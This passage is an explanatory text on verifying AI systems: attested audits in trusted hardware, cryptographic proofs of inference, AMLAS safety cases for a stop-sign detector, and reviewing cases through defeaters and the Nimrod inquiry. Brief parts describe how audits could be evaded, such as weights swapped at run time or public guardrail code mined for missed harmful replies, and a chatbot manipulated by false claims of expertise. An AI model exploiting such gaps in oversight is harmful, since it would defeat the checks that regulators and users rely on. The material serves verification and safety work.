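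Later, when the public uses the model, another TEE downloads the logged attestations and checks the hash of the model that the developer loads. If the hash is wrong, the TEE shuts down. Otherwise it answers the user's prompt and signs a statement linking the model, its audit score, the prompt and the reply. A user who gets a harmful reply can show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. The operator of a self-driving car could prove after an accident that the model driving the car had passed an audit.

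### What the trial cost

The researchers tried the audit step on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same tests on ordinary processors and on a graphics processor.

| Set-up | Model | Tokens per second | Price per hour | Price per 100,000 tokens |
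|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | 4-bit | 1.84 | $0.38 | $5.80 |
| No TEE, 4 cores | 4-bit | 2.04 | $0.19 | $2.61 |
| No TEE, 8 cores | 4-bit | 3.54 | $0.38 | $3.01 |
| No TEE, GPU | 16-bit | 202 | $0.89 | $0.12 |

At the TEE's speed, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours. The GPU needs about eight minutes.

The paper reports that the audit costs 21.7 times as much as running the model on a GPU. That figure is $2.61, the cost on ordinary processors outside a TEE, divided by $0.12, the cost on the GPU. Inside the TEE, the cost was $5.80, or about 48 times the GPU cost. Isolation itself added very little, since it made the same four cores only 10% slower. The cost roughly doubled because the TEE needed a larger machine, and most of the remaining difference comes from not using a GPU.

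The researchers expected that a TEE with a GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times. Others have since built such systems. *PAL\*M* (2026) combines Intel's isolated virtual machines with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and can attest to evaluation, fine-tuning and compression. It also uses a special hash for large data sets that the program reads in random order from external storage. *EnclaveX* (2026) uses the newer H200 GPU and takes about 1.2 seconds per attestation, which is negligible compared with an audit that lasts hours.

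A regulator may not be able to rely on a system even if its parts work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers using trusted execution environments (TEEs) to prove facts such as which safety test someone ran and its result, but rates this as needing research and development before governments could depend on it for AI chips. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that none of 20 mechanisms for governing models in use is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

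The reader also has to trust the company that supplies the hardware, which in the trial was Amazon. Running the audit separately on several companies' hardware would let each reader choose which attestation to believe. But it would make leaks more likely, because one broken TEE would be enough to expose the model or the test questions.

### What a compressed model's score says about the full one

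The design in *Attestable Audits* allows a developer to audit a compressed model and then offer the full model to the public. The attestation from the preparation step proves that the compressed model was derived from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

On the trial's knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4%, or 57.4% excluding answers the software couldn't read. For the full model, the paper gives 54.6% and 58.9%, which appear to be the same two measures. The compressed model was therefore slightly weaker, so its score is a cautious estimate of the full model's knowledge if the requirement sets a minimum. If the requirement is that a model can't help with something dangerous, the compressed model's score could understate the danger, because the full model may succeed where the compressed one fails.

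For toxic replies, the compressed model failed on 12 of 500 prompts and the full model on 13. The non-inferiority formula gives an upper bound of 1.8 percentage points on how much higher the full model's failure rate could be, so its true rate could still be well over 50% higher than the compressed model's. A developer who wants to use the compressed model's audit for the full model should agree on a margin and test both versions on the same prompts, though it is simpler to release the version that passed.

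### Changes while the program is running

The measurement in an ordinary attestation covers the program as it was at startup. Widely used machine-learning libraries have security flaws, and an attacker who exploits one could replace the weights after the TEE has hashed them, or send a request to a smaller model on the same machine, without changing how the attestation looks.

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system for proving which model produced an output. Before deployment, a modified compiler rewrites the program so that a monitor checks nearly every write to memory and every jump to an address computed while the program runs. When a user requests a model, the monitor sets a flag to 1. The flag changes to 0 if any code outside that model's section tries to write to the output,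 or if the program jumps somewhere it shouldn't. The hardware then signs the flag together with the input and output, so a reader can tell whether only the requested model produced the answer.

With the checks, a decision tree took 1.07 times as long to run on average, and a simple neural network took 2.13 times as long. These results are only weak evidence of how much the checks would slow a large language model, which does most of its calculations on a GPU. The compiler needs the program's source code, and the design doesn't cover physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

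### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights or relying on trusted hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each answer, the developer's software expresses the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and proves that it has numbers that satisfy them all. Anyone can check the proof without the weights. A run-time monitor like EVOLVE's is unnecessary because an answer from different weights would not match the commitment.

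Until recently, cryptographic proofs of inference took too much computation for most audits. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. For a model of the size used in the audit trial, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports 150 seconds per token. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

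Two systems published in November 2026 handle such models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which hides the model's weights. Solberg notes that it works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, and proves about 111 tokens a second on one GPU. According to Song, proving takes around 71 to 93 times as long as processing the same text on an ordinary server.

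Solberg's own system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. That is about $1.56 per 100,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of the price in the TEE trial for a model four times as large. The comparison is rough because the two prices may count tokens differently. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

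Both systems replace the model's decimal arithmetic with whole numbers, so they prove what a slightly different model did. In Sable's main test, the whole-number version's top-ranked next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. For two other models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on the MMLU knowledge benchmark, so overall quality can be similar even when the wording differs. The developer still has to deploy the whole-number version or show that it is equivalent to the original, as with a compressed model.

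Song proposes a way to prove samples of the calculation in its original arithmetic. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation and still pass. Lowering this limit to a tenth of the calculation would require 2,073 samples instead of 315.

An auditor also has to check how much of a reply the proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token. That is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, but not for a long reply, where a toxic sentence could come later. An optional setting checks every token against a looser rule. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops.

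### Public replay

Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, argues that the public should be able to replay the tests that AI companies cite when they release a model. Outsiders currently can't confirm that the tested system is the one in use or that the published transcript is complete. Tang compares this with operating systems, where reproducible builds let people check each component against its hash.

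A replay would need all the fields in the record, and identical arithmetic or an agreed tolerance for small differences. It would also make the questions public, so developers could train later models on them and the test would lose its value as verification data. A TEE avoids this by keeping the questions secret, but then the public can't judge whether they were good. One compromise is to keep the questions secret while the test is in use and publish them when a new set replaces them. Their hash in the log would show that nobody had changed them in the meantime.

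### A valid attestation of a weak test

Like a signature, a valid attestation doesn't show that the test was worth running. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues measured, caught only 54% of unsafe content. A user who received an unsafe reply that it missed would also receive a valid proof that the guardrail had checked that reply. The guardrail's code has to be public for the proof to work, so a dishonest developer could study it for harmful replies that it lets through.

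The toxicity benchmark in the *Attestable Audits* trial has a similar weakness. Only 1.78% of its prompts are jailbreak attempts, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, so a sample of 500 contains about nine. Even if a model resisted all nine, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such prompts would be 28%. The attestation would still be valid, and a reviewer would have to see the prompts to notice how few were jailbreak attempts.

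## Building an assurance case from the results

A signed record can prove that a particular stop-sign detector scored 0.92 on a particular test, but someone still has to explain why that score makes the detector safe enough for a car. In an assurance case, this explanation is an argument, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines as a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim. Supporting claims may themselves need support, and the series ends at evidence.

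### One argument in two notations

Suppose the botanical garden wants to argue that its flower app is good enough to lend to visitors. Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Written as text, the diagram might look like this:

```
G1  Goal: The app is good enough to lend to visitors
    C1  Context: Visitors photograph the garden's flowers
                 with borrowed devices
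    A1  Assumption: The garden will not plant new kinds of
                    flower this season
    S1  Strategy: Show that the app is accurate and fast
        J1  Justification: In a trial, visitors complained only
                           about wrong names and long waits
        G2  Goal: The app is right at least 90% of the time
                  in every section
            Sn1  Solution: Accuracy report
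        G3  Goal: The app answers within five seconds
            Sn2  Solution: Timing report
```

GSN calls claims "goals" and pieces of evidence "solutions". The context limits where the top claim applies. The consultancy Adelard defines an assumption as a supporting proposition that has no support within the argument. Here, the claim could become false if the gardeners planted flowers that the model had never seen. The strategy explains how the garden divides the top claim into sub-claims, and the justification explains why.

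A team can build this structure from the top down or start from the evidence it already has. In the bottom-up method that SCSC describes, the team first writes a goal that states only what the evidence shows. For the garden's accuracy test, the goal would be "the model named 184 of 200 pictures correctly". The team can then easily see that this result does not establish G2, because 20 pictures from each section are too few to show 90% accuracy in every section. If the garden put the accuracy report directly under G2, the team could easily miss this gap because the diagram would look complete.

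The main alternative to GSN is the claims, arguments and evidence (CAE) form. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used it in a report on autonomous systems for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In CAE, the garden's argument might be:

```
Claim: The app is good enough to lend to visitors this season
  Argument (concretion): "Good enough" means right at least 90%
      of the time in every section, and an answer in five seconds
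    Side claim: Visitors need nothing else from the app
  Claim: The app meets both limits
    Argument (decomposition): Check each limit separately
      Side claim: Both checks used the same version of the app
    Claim: The app is right at least 90% of the time in every section
      Evidence: Accuracy report
    Claim: The app answers within five seconds
      Evidence: Timing report
```

Bloomfield and colleagues build arguments from five standard blocks. Concretion gives a vague claim a precise meaning, and decomposition splits a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. The fourth block derives a claim from a calculation or proof, and the fifth bases a claim directly on evidence.

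Each block has a side claim that explains why the step is valid. The side claim about versions covers a problem missing from the GSN diagram. If the garden measured accuracy with a large model on a workstation, and speed with a smaller model on a borrowed device, both reports could be correct even though no single version meets both limits. A GSN user could add the same point as another goal, so the difference between the two methods is partly habit. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their outlines to save space, but they say that a real case needs them. Some engineers instead use claim trees, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes as a simplified version of GSN.

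### Argument patterns

Writing an argument from scratch takes a lot of work, so engineers reuse argument patterns, which are arguments with blanks to fill in. In AMLAS, for example, the top goal is "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". A team working on the car would replace "{ML component}" with "the object detection component".

Patterns help to spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. It is easy to fill in the blanks without thinking. In their example, the blank for the system description might become "System and architecture report 2.04". The diagram would look the same even if that report described an outdated version of the car.

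A team could fill in every blank about performance truthfully and still approve Detector C, which has perfect average precision despite its oversized boxes. The team would find the error only by questioning the step from the safety requirements to the score.

Bloomfield and colleagues contrast a legal template for a will, where someone has already done the thinking and the user only adds the details, with a Word template, which handles routine matters and leaves the harder work to the user. They want safety patterns to support the user's own thinking, so they discuss what could be wrong with each one.

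A pattern also doesn't specify how to get the evidence. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues therefore combined their patterns with a development process in which each activity produces evidence for a particular claim. AMLAS uses the same approach.

### How the AMLAS argument fits together

The six stages of AMLAS are safety assurance scoping, safety requirements assurance, data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out the first version, and Paterson and colleagues later revised parts of it. Each stage ends with a piece of the argument, and the pieces fit together like this:

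```
The detector meets its safety requirements in the car's environment
  Development
    The model's requirements capture the safety requirements  (stage 2)
    The model meets its requirements                          (stage 5)
      Confidence in the data                                  (stage 3)
      Confidence in the way the team trained the model        (stage 4)
  Deployment
    The detector still meets the safety requirements
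    once it is part of the car                                (stage 6)
```

The results of stage 5 directly support the claim that the model meets its requirements. Stages 3 and 4 give reasons to trust those results, so good data and careful training can't make up for a failed test. The table shows the work in stages 3 to 6.

| Stage | What goes in | What the team does | What comes out | Claim it supports |
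|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Data management | The model's safety requirements | Sets requirements for the data, collects it and checks it | Three data sets, a justification of the data requirements, a log of how the team made the data, and the results of the checks | The data is sufficient for developing and verifying the model |
| 4. Model learning | The model's requirements, development data and internal test data | Trains many candidates, tests them and chooses one | The model, a development log and internal test results | The team developed the model adequately |
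| 5. Model verification | The model, its requirements and verification data | Tests the model independently and, where possible, proves some of its properties | Verification results and a log of the methods | The model meets each requirement on inputs that the developers didn't use |
| 6. Model deployment | The model, descriptions of the car and its environment, and the specification of the car's computer | Checks assumptions about the hardware and tests the model in the car | A log of assumptions, a report on the hardware and integration test results | The detector still meets the safety requirements in the car |

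A failure in verification may send the team back to collect more data or reconsider a requirement.

### Stage 3: data

The team first decides what the data must be like. Under AMLAS, it has to consider relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

Relevance means that the data matches the conditions in which the car will drive. In the stop-sign example, the car is for British roads but the images come from Germany, so Paterson and colleagues remove images of signs that don't apply in Britain. They accept images from a different camera because it performs comparably and has the same resolution.

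This evidence shows that the images contain suitable signs in enough detail, but it doesn't cover which side of the road the signs are on. Germans drive on the right, so most of their signs are on the right, while most British signs are on the left. A detector trained on German roads might learn to detect signs mainly on the right. Flipping the images would move the signs to the left, but it would also reverse the word "STOP". The team could test for this bias by comparing the detector's results on German images with its results on a smaller set from Britain.

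Completeness means the data covers the conditions in the requirements. In the example, the data must include every viable combination of these conditions. A check finds too few images with heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.

Adding examples of heavy rain fixes the shortage, but doesn't show that the data includes every combination of conditions. All the heavy rain could be in daylight, for example. Hawkins and colleagues describe a stricter check for a system that recognises 43 kinds of sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction. The team looks for all 16,856 combinations and explains why any missing ones don't matter.

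The team also has to assume that synthetic rain resembles real rain. Software can easily draw streaks across an image but leave out drops on the lens or reflections from a wet road. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to identify such differences and show that they don't affect safety. The best evidence would be a test on real images of heavy rain that the team kept out of training. If the same software generates the rain for both training and verification, a detector could pass by learning the software's version of rain.

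Accuracy concerns the labels as well as the images. In a study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, three specialists labelled retinal scans by majority vote. A model for reading the scans made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced those labels with ones the same specialists had agreed through adjudication. For the stop signs, each labelled box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. Paterson and colleagues offer the labellers' training and a check on a random sample of boxes as evidence.

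The labelling rule sets no upper limit on box size. Staff who drew every box 10% too large would still be following it, and the detector would learn to do the same. The test labels would contain the same error, so the detector would get a perfect score, as detector C did. The rule should therefore limit the extra space around a sign. The example also describes training staff to label partly hidden vehicles, but the requirement is about partly hidden signs. This is probably a slip, but in a real safety case that training would be evidence for a different claim.

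Balance usually means having similar numbers of examples of each kind of object. The team in the example removes some of the many speed-limit signs and merges several rare wildlife warnings into one category. Neither change should harm a stop-sign detector much, but merging categories doesn't meet the original requirement for equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code. A data set with equal numbers of each sign can still have very few pictures taken at night. In a medical example from Hawkins and colleagues, 93.6% of the patients in the training data for DeepMind's model of acute kidney failure were male.

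According to Hawkins and colleagues, even data that passes all four checks can't guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements, so the team only has to show that the data makes this possible.

### Stage 4: learning

The developers in the example choose YOLO, an established type of object detector. They start with the weights of a model from a self-driving truck because this is cheaper than training from scratch. They expect this to work because trucks and cars encounter similar scenes. That is plausible, but a truck's camera may be much higher up and so record signs from a different angle. The developers log each choice, with the reason for it and any improvement they observed.

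The developers then train many candidates and test each on the internal test data, which they haven't used for training. Several meet the requirements. Some of these miss fewer signs and others raise fewer false alarms, so the developers look for a Pareto-optimal model, meaning one that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. To choose among the Pareto-optimal models, they must judge whether missing a sign in one frame is worse than detecting one that isn't there.

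Choosing the best of many models also makes the internal test result too optimistic. Suppose 20 candidates would each find 94% of signs in the long run, just short of a 95% requirement. On a test with 500 signs, the best of them would typically score about 96% if their mistakes were unrelated. The effect would be smaller in practice because the candidates would probably miss many of the same signs.

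In the AMLAS pattern, the team has to show that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were appropriate. All three claims cite the same development log, which the developers wrote themselves. The log is good evidence that they had reasons for their choices, and it helps to explain later failures. In the next stage, the team assesses whether those choices led to a safe detector.

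### Stage 5: verification

The verification team gathers its own data and keeps it from the developers. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who know about a particular failure can usually find a model that avoids it, but the model may still fail in similar situations. The more critical the model, the more independent its verification needs to be, which may mean using data from other hospitals or having separate engineers do the testing.

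Verification data is meant to make the model fail. It has to be realistic, but it doesn't need to be balanced or complete. For the stop signs, the verification team adds images from the extremes of each condition, as well as combinations that have caused trouble for human drivers or earlier self-driving systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. If the team can't get real photographs of these conditions, it alters existing ones.

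Fog is a particular concern because of the car's sensors, and Paterson and colleagues use it as the example for a more detailed test. They add increasing amounts of simulated fog to the images and plot the detector's mean average precision at each level. In their illustrative plot, the score falls below the required 0.90 once the fog passes a perturbation level of 0.5. They say the team may argue that the detector meets its robustness requirement if 0.5 is more fog than the car will normally meet.

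To make that argument, the team needs to know what 0.5 means on a road. The requirement lists fog only as none, low, medium or high, and Paterson and colleagues don't convert the level to a distance. One way to do so is to assume that the level ε is the share of a sign's light that fog replaces with plain grey. A standard formula for fog then gives:

ε = 1 − e^(−3d/V)

Here d is the distance to the sign and V is the visibility. With a visibility of 350 metres, a sign 80 metres away is at a level of 0.5, just within the limit. With a visibility of 100 metres, the same sign is at 0.91, and the level doesn't fall to 0.5 until the car is 23 metres away. The safety requirement applies from 80 metres, so if the assumption about ε is right, the test supports using the detector in light fog but not in dense fog.

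The test also doesn't show that the detector is at least as good in fog as a highly competent human driver, which was its stated aim, because no human drivers take part. To support that claim, the team would have to show drivers the same foggy scenes and compare their results with the detector's, with an agreed margin for any difference.

Teams can sometimes support test results with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the model has a certain property. DeepCert, the method in the fog example, can prove that no fog below a certain level will cause the model to misclassify a particular image. Such a proof is stronger than testing a few levels because it covers every level in between. But it applies only to the images the team examined and the kind of fog it simulated. Hawkins and colleagues similarly note that proving a small change to any pixel won't alter the result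 reveals little about how the model will cope with rain. Formal methods also can't yet handle many of the large networks that companies use.

For each requirement, the team has to show that the model passed, that the verification data was suitable, and that the test computer was similar enough to the one in the car.

### Stage 6: deployment

In the example, the car has the computer that the team expected, but it needs a lighter software library. Converting the model for this library compresses its weights, which may make it less accurate. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the verification on the car's own hardware.

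The repeated test supports a claim about the compressed model, which is the one that will run in the car. The team also has to repeat the fog analysis and any proofs, because the existing ones apply to the original weights. It should also measure directly whether the compressed model meets the safety requirements, in case compression has shifted the bounding boxes slightly.

Speed also matters. If the detector processes 10 frames a second when the designers expected 30, its score on each frame may be unchanged, but the car will have only a third as many chances to detect a sign.

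The two versions of AMLAS require different logs for deployment. Hawkins and colleagues ask the team to predict how the model might go wrong and record this in an "erroneous behaviour log". For example, the detector might lose a pedestrian for a few frames behind a parked van. The car can ignore the gap because the person is still there. Paterson and colleagues replaced this log with one that records assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs. A careful team would keep both logs, because a model can make mistakes even when every assumption holds. Both versions also require monitoring after deployment.

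### Where AMLAS stops

AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning done before deployment. Paterson and colleagues focus on components such as image classifiers, and they say that other kinds of machine learning, including reinforcement learning, need further work. Large language models are outside their main focus.

AMLAS also covers only the learned component. Its argument assumes that someone has identified the right safety requirements for that component, and the evidence for this belongs in the safety case for the whole car. If vandals have removed a stop sign, even a perfect detector will find nothing, and the car still has to avoid a collision. Paterson and colleagues therefore say that teams must combine AMLAS with guidance for the whole system, such as the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. They also leave open how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the four properties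 of the data on safety grounds.

### Systems without a fixed specification or a right answer

The stop-sign argument depends on knowing what the detector is for and which answers are correct. But a chatbot's developers may discover some of its abilities only after training it, and people may disagree about what counts as a good answer. Another company often controls the underlying model and can change it without notice. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* to find out what kinds of argument might work for such systems.

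Safety claims can be sorted into three types. An assertion-based claim is that a system is safe, or at least as safe as something else. A constrained claim applies only under stated conditions, such as text questions from authorised staff. A capability-limited claim is that the system can't do something harmful because its designers have blocked the action, the model lacks the ability, or the model refuses.

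There are six types of argument. The examples in the table imagine that the botanical garden has added a chatbot that answers questions about plants:

| Argument | Reason to accept the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Several safeguards together meet the criteria | A filter blocks questions about eating plants, and staff review any that get through |
| Comparative | The system is no worse than an accepted alternative | The chatbot makes no more dangerous mistakes than the garden's volunteers |
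| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a limit, or the team followed a risk framework | Dangerous answers are rarer than the garden's agreed limit |
| Causal | The team found the cause of a failure and removed it | A change to the instructions stopped the chatbot from confusing two berries |
| Capability-oriented | The system can't cause the harm | The chatbot has no means of ordering plants or sending messages |
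| Normative | The system follows a recognised standard | The garden followed official guidance on advice about poisonous plants |

Lee and colleagues group evidence into seven categories: tests and user studies, comparisons with a baseline, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from real use, and studies of the model's internal workings. The categories can overlap, so a single safety case normally uses several pieces of evidence from each.

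They also label the kind of reasoning that connects evidence to a claim, because each kind can fail in a different way. A deductive argument can fail because a premise is false. An inductive argument generalises from tests, so it depends on whether the tests resemble real use. Abductive reasoning looks for the most plausible explanation of a failure, but that explanation may be wrong. Statistical reasoning depends on assumptions such as independent trials, and an analogy with an older system weakens as the two systems diverge.

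For systems without a complete specification, Lee and colleagues propose a pattern based on discovery. Suppose testers find that the garden's chatbot describes yew berries as safe whenever a visitor claims to be a botanist. The team suspects that claims of expertise influence the chatbot's answers too much, so the team changes the instructions and tests the chatbot again. The chatbot may pass the original questions even if this explanation is wrong. New questions from supposed doctors and chefs would test the explanation. The team then adds the failure, the repair and the new results to the safety case, and limits the top claim to the uses it has examined.

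When there is no right answer to test against, they suggest a comparison. They apply this to government tenders, where two human reviewers normally score each bid and an AI model could replace one of them. A bid has no objectively correct score, so the claim is that the new arrangement is no worse than the old one:

R(new) − R(old) ≤ δ

R is a measure of risk, such as how often reviewers disagree, and δ is the largest acceptable increase in R. The team has to show that the whole range of plausible differences in R stays below δ. It can also check how much the model's answers change when someone rewords a question, how well the model performs related tasks, and how it responds to people who try to make it fail.

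Such a comparison can't show that the old arrangement was any good. Agreement between the model and human reviewers also may not reflect quality. If both tend to favour long bids, they will agree more often, and the measured risk will fall even though short bids still lose unfairly. Lee and colleagues recognise that the choice of baseline needs justification. In the studies they reviewed, comparative claims often lacked a numerical limit or any account of how well the baseline had been checked.

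Some of their labels could give a team too much confidence. Their summary lists arguments about a model's built-in limits as deductive, including the argument that a model is safe because its training makes it refuse dangerous requests. But the evidence for that argument is a set of tests in which the model refused, so the conclusion is a generalisation and could fail on the next request. Another of their examples has two premises, that a system follows a safety framework and that no system following the framework poses an unacceptable risk. The logic is valid, but almost all the doubt is about the second premise, which would need a great deal of evidence.

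The taxonomy is most useful for getting a team to specify what kind of claim it is making and what could undermine it. There is little evidence yet that it leads to better safety cases, since Lee and colleagues tried only one of their four patterns, in a single case study. They also accept test results without examining how a team produced them, so a team still needs a process like the one in AMLAS to produce evidence worth using in an argument.

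## Reviewing an assurance case and finding its weak points

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system deployed, so someone else has to check it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the four steps that the GSN standard sets out for this review. First, the reviewer works out how the claims, context and evidence fit together. Second, the reviewer looks for structural errors, such as an unsupported claim or a circular argument. Third, the reviewer checks that the wording is complete and unambiguous. Finally, the reviewer judges whether the evidence and reasoning are convincing, which takes the most knowledge of the system. When a case runs to hundreds of pages, reviewers can spend most of their time on its presentation and barely reach this last step.

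### Doubting the claim, the evidence or the inference

In the last step, the reviewer looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. Suppose a team claims that its detector finds any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres, and its evidence is an average precision of 0.92:

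| Kind of defeater | What it challenges | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | On a test drive, the detector missed one sign in every frame | Improve the detector or narrow the claim |
| Undermining | The evidence | The developers trained the detector on some of the test images | Repeat the test with new images |
| Undercutting | The inference | A detector can score 0.92 and find only 92% of signs | Measure the share of frames directly |

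Only the rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. If the test images were in the training data, the detector may still be good enough, but the test doesn't show that it is. Undercutting defeaters like this one are easy to miss because the score can be correct and the claim can look reasonable.

A reviewer can also go wrong by checking only that evidence exists. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) presents 64 constructed cases in which an AI agent made a decision and left some records of it. The task was to judge whether the records were enough to establish facts such as who had authorised the action. Automatic checks that looked only for a log or a correctly formatted record overstated what the records supported in 75% of cases. That percentage depends on which faults Solozobov built into the cases, so it doesn't estimate how often real reviewers make this mistake. A more detailed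 method never overstated the evidence, but its average accuracy was only 56%.

### Defeater Cards

A vague defeater gives a team little to investigate. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found several vague defeaters in the literature that amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and turned these into a standard form. The form has sections for what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, and how the team will deal with it.

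One of their examples concerns a small drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. The safety case claims that the drone reliably detects nearby hazards in the air because it combines radar, cameras and position signals from other aircraft. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify errors they share, and the drone may then switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions.

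The card has enough detail for a reviewer to question the proposed remedy, which is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That may prevent glare, but it doesn't address the other causes the card lists, radar clutter and partly hidden obstacles.

Gohar and colleagues tried the form on the drone and on a circuit made of DNA, and they published 12 more cards. They haven't yet studied how other people use it. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out serious doubts or fills the case with minor ones it can easily answer. A long list of resolved defeaters is therefore weak evidence of a thorough review.

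### The Nimrod inquiry

Authors can also overlook serious doubts because they already believe that the system is safe. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The standard example is the RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died.

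The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers, according to the inquiry report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This record was poor evidence of safety because the aircraft was ageing and the RAF was now using it more heavily. The record also included repeated fuel leaks, which people had come to accept as normal.

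In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) looks back on the Nimrod inquiry, which he led. The manufacturers wrote the safety case without any help from the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base, few of whom knew it existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It also didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

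More broadly, Haddon-Cave criticises military safety cases for tending to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", in which people argued that equipment was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe. He thinks GSN can encourage this, because the goal at the top of the diagram is already the desired answer. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and giving front-line staff a major part in writing them. He still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors.

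The inquiry is strong evidence that a safety case can give false comfort, but bias was only part of the problem. The Ministry of Defence was also coping with funding cuts and a major reorganisation. People signed off the case while many of its risks were still open, so searching harder for doubts wouldn't have been enough without a rule that open doubts block approval.

### Making doubt part of the method

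*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes a systematic search for defeaters part of building the case. For example, the team may write a counter-case to argue that a claim is false.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain what happens to each doubt. Suppose a reviewer objects that nobody has tested the stop-sign detector on damaged signs in fog. The reviewer attaches this doubt to the claim that the detector is robust. That claim now counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the one at the top. The team then has three options:

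- If the doubt is correct, the team changes the case, and possibly the detector.
- If the doubt is mistaken, the team adds an argument that refutes it and keeps both on record for later reviewers.
- If the flaw is real but insignificant, the team can accept it as a residual risk, with a justification.

A refutation can have defeaters of its own. If the team answers the objection with a test in simulated fog, another reviewer can object that the simulation is unrealistic, and the original doubt is open again until someone settles the new objection.

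Under this rule, the Nimrod's open risks would have left its top claim unsupported. But a team in a hurry can get around the rule by calling a serious flaw insignificant and accepting it as a residual risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to advanced AI and proposes a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, since new ones can also appear after deployment.

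The software for Assurance 2.0 treats every step in the argument as sound unless someone attaches a defeater, so a case that nobody has reviewed can look the same as one that survived months of criticism. Reviewers should also record which steps they examined and found no fault with.

In eliminative argumentation, the team goes further and builds the whole case from doubts, listing the ways the top claim could be false and trying to rule out each one. The Software Engineering Institute (2012) laid the groundwork for this method in a report on confidence in assurance cases. Logically, it can be the same as arguing for the claim directly. For example, the claim that the flower app is right at least 90% of the time in each of the garden's ten sections is false only if the app falls below 90% in at least one of them. Ruling out those ten possibilities takes the same ten tests as supporting the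 claim.

The two approaches may still lead people to think differently. A team that asks how its app could fail may think of visitors photographing wilted flowers, which a team collecting favourable results could easily overlook. But no list of possible failures is sure to be complete, so the team also needs to support the claim that it has thought of everything, which is often the hardest claim in the case to defend.

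### Evidence that shares a mistake

Teams often support an important claim with several pieces of evidence, and a reviewer should ask whether all the evidence could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a team runs two tests, and each has a 10% chance of passing an inadequate model. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that both pass an inadequate model is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Now suppose both tests use the same badly labelled data, and this flaw causes half of each test's errors. In 5% of cases, the flaw misleads both tests at once. In the other 95%, each test must still go wrong about 5.3% of the time to make up its total of 10%. The chance that both tests mislead the team is therefore:

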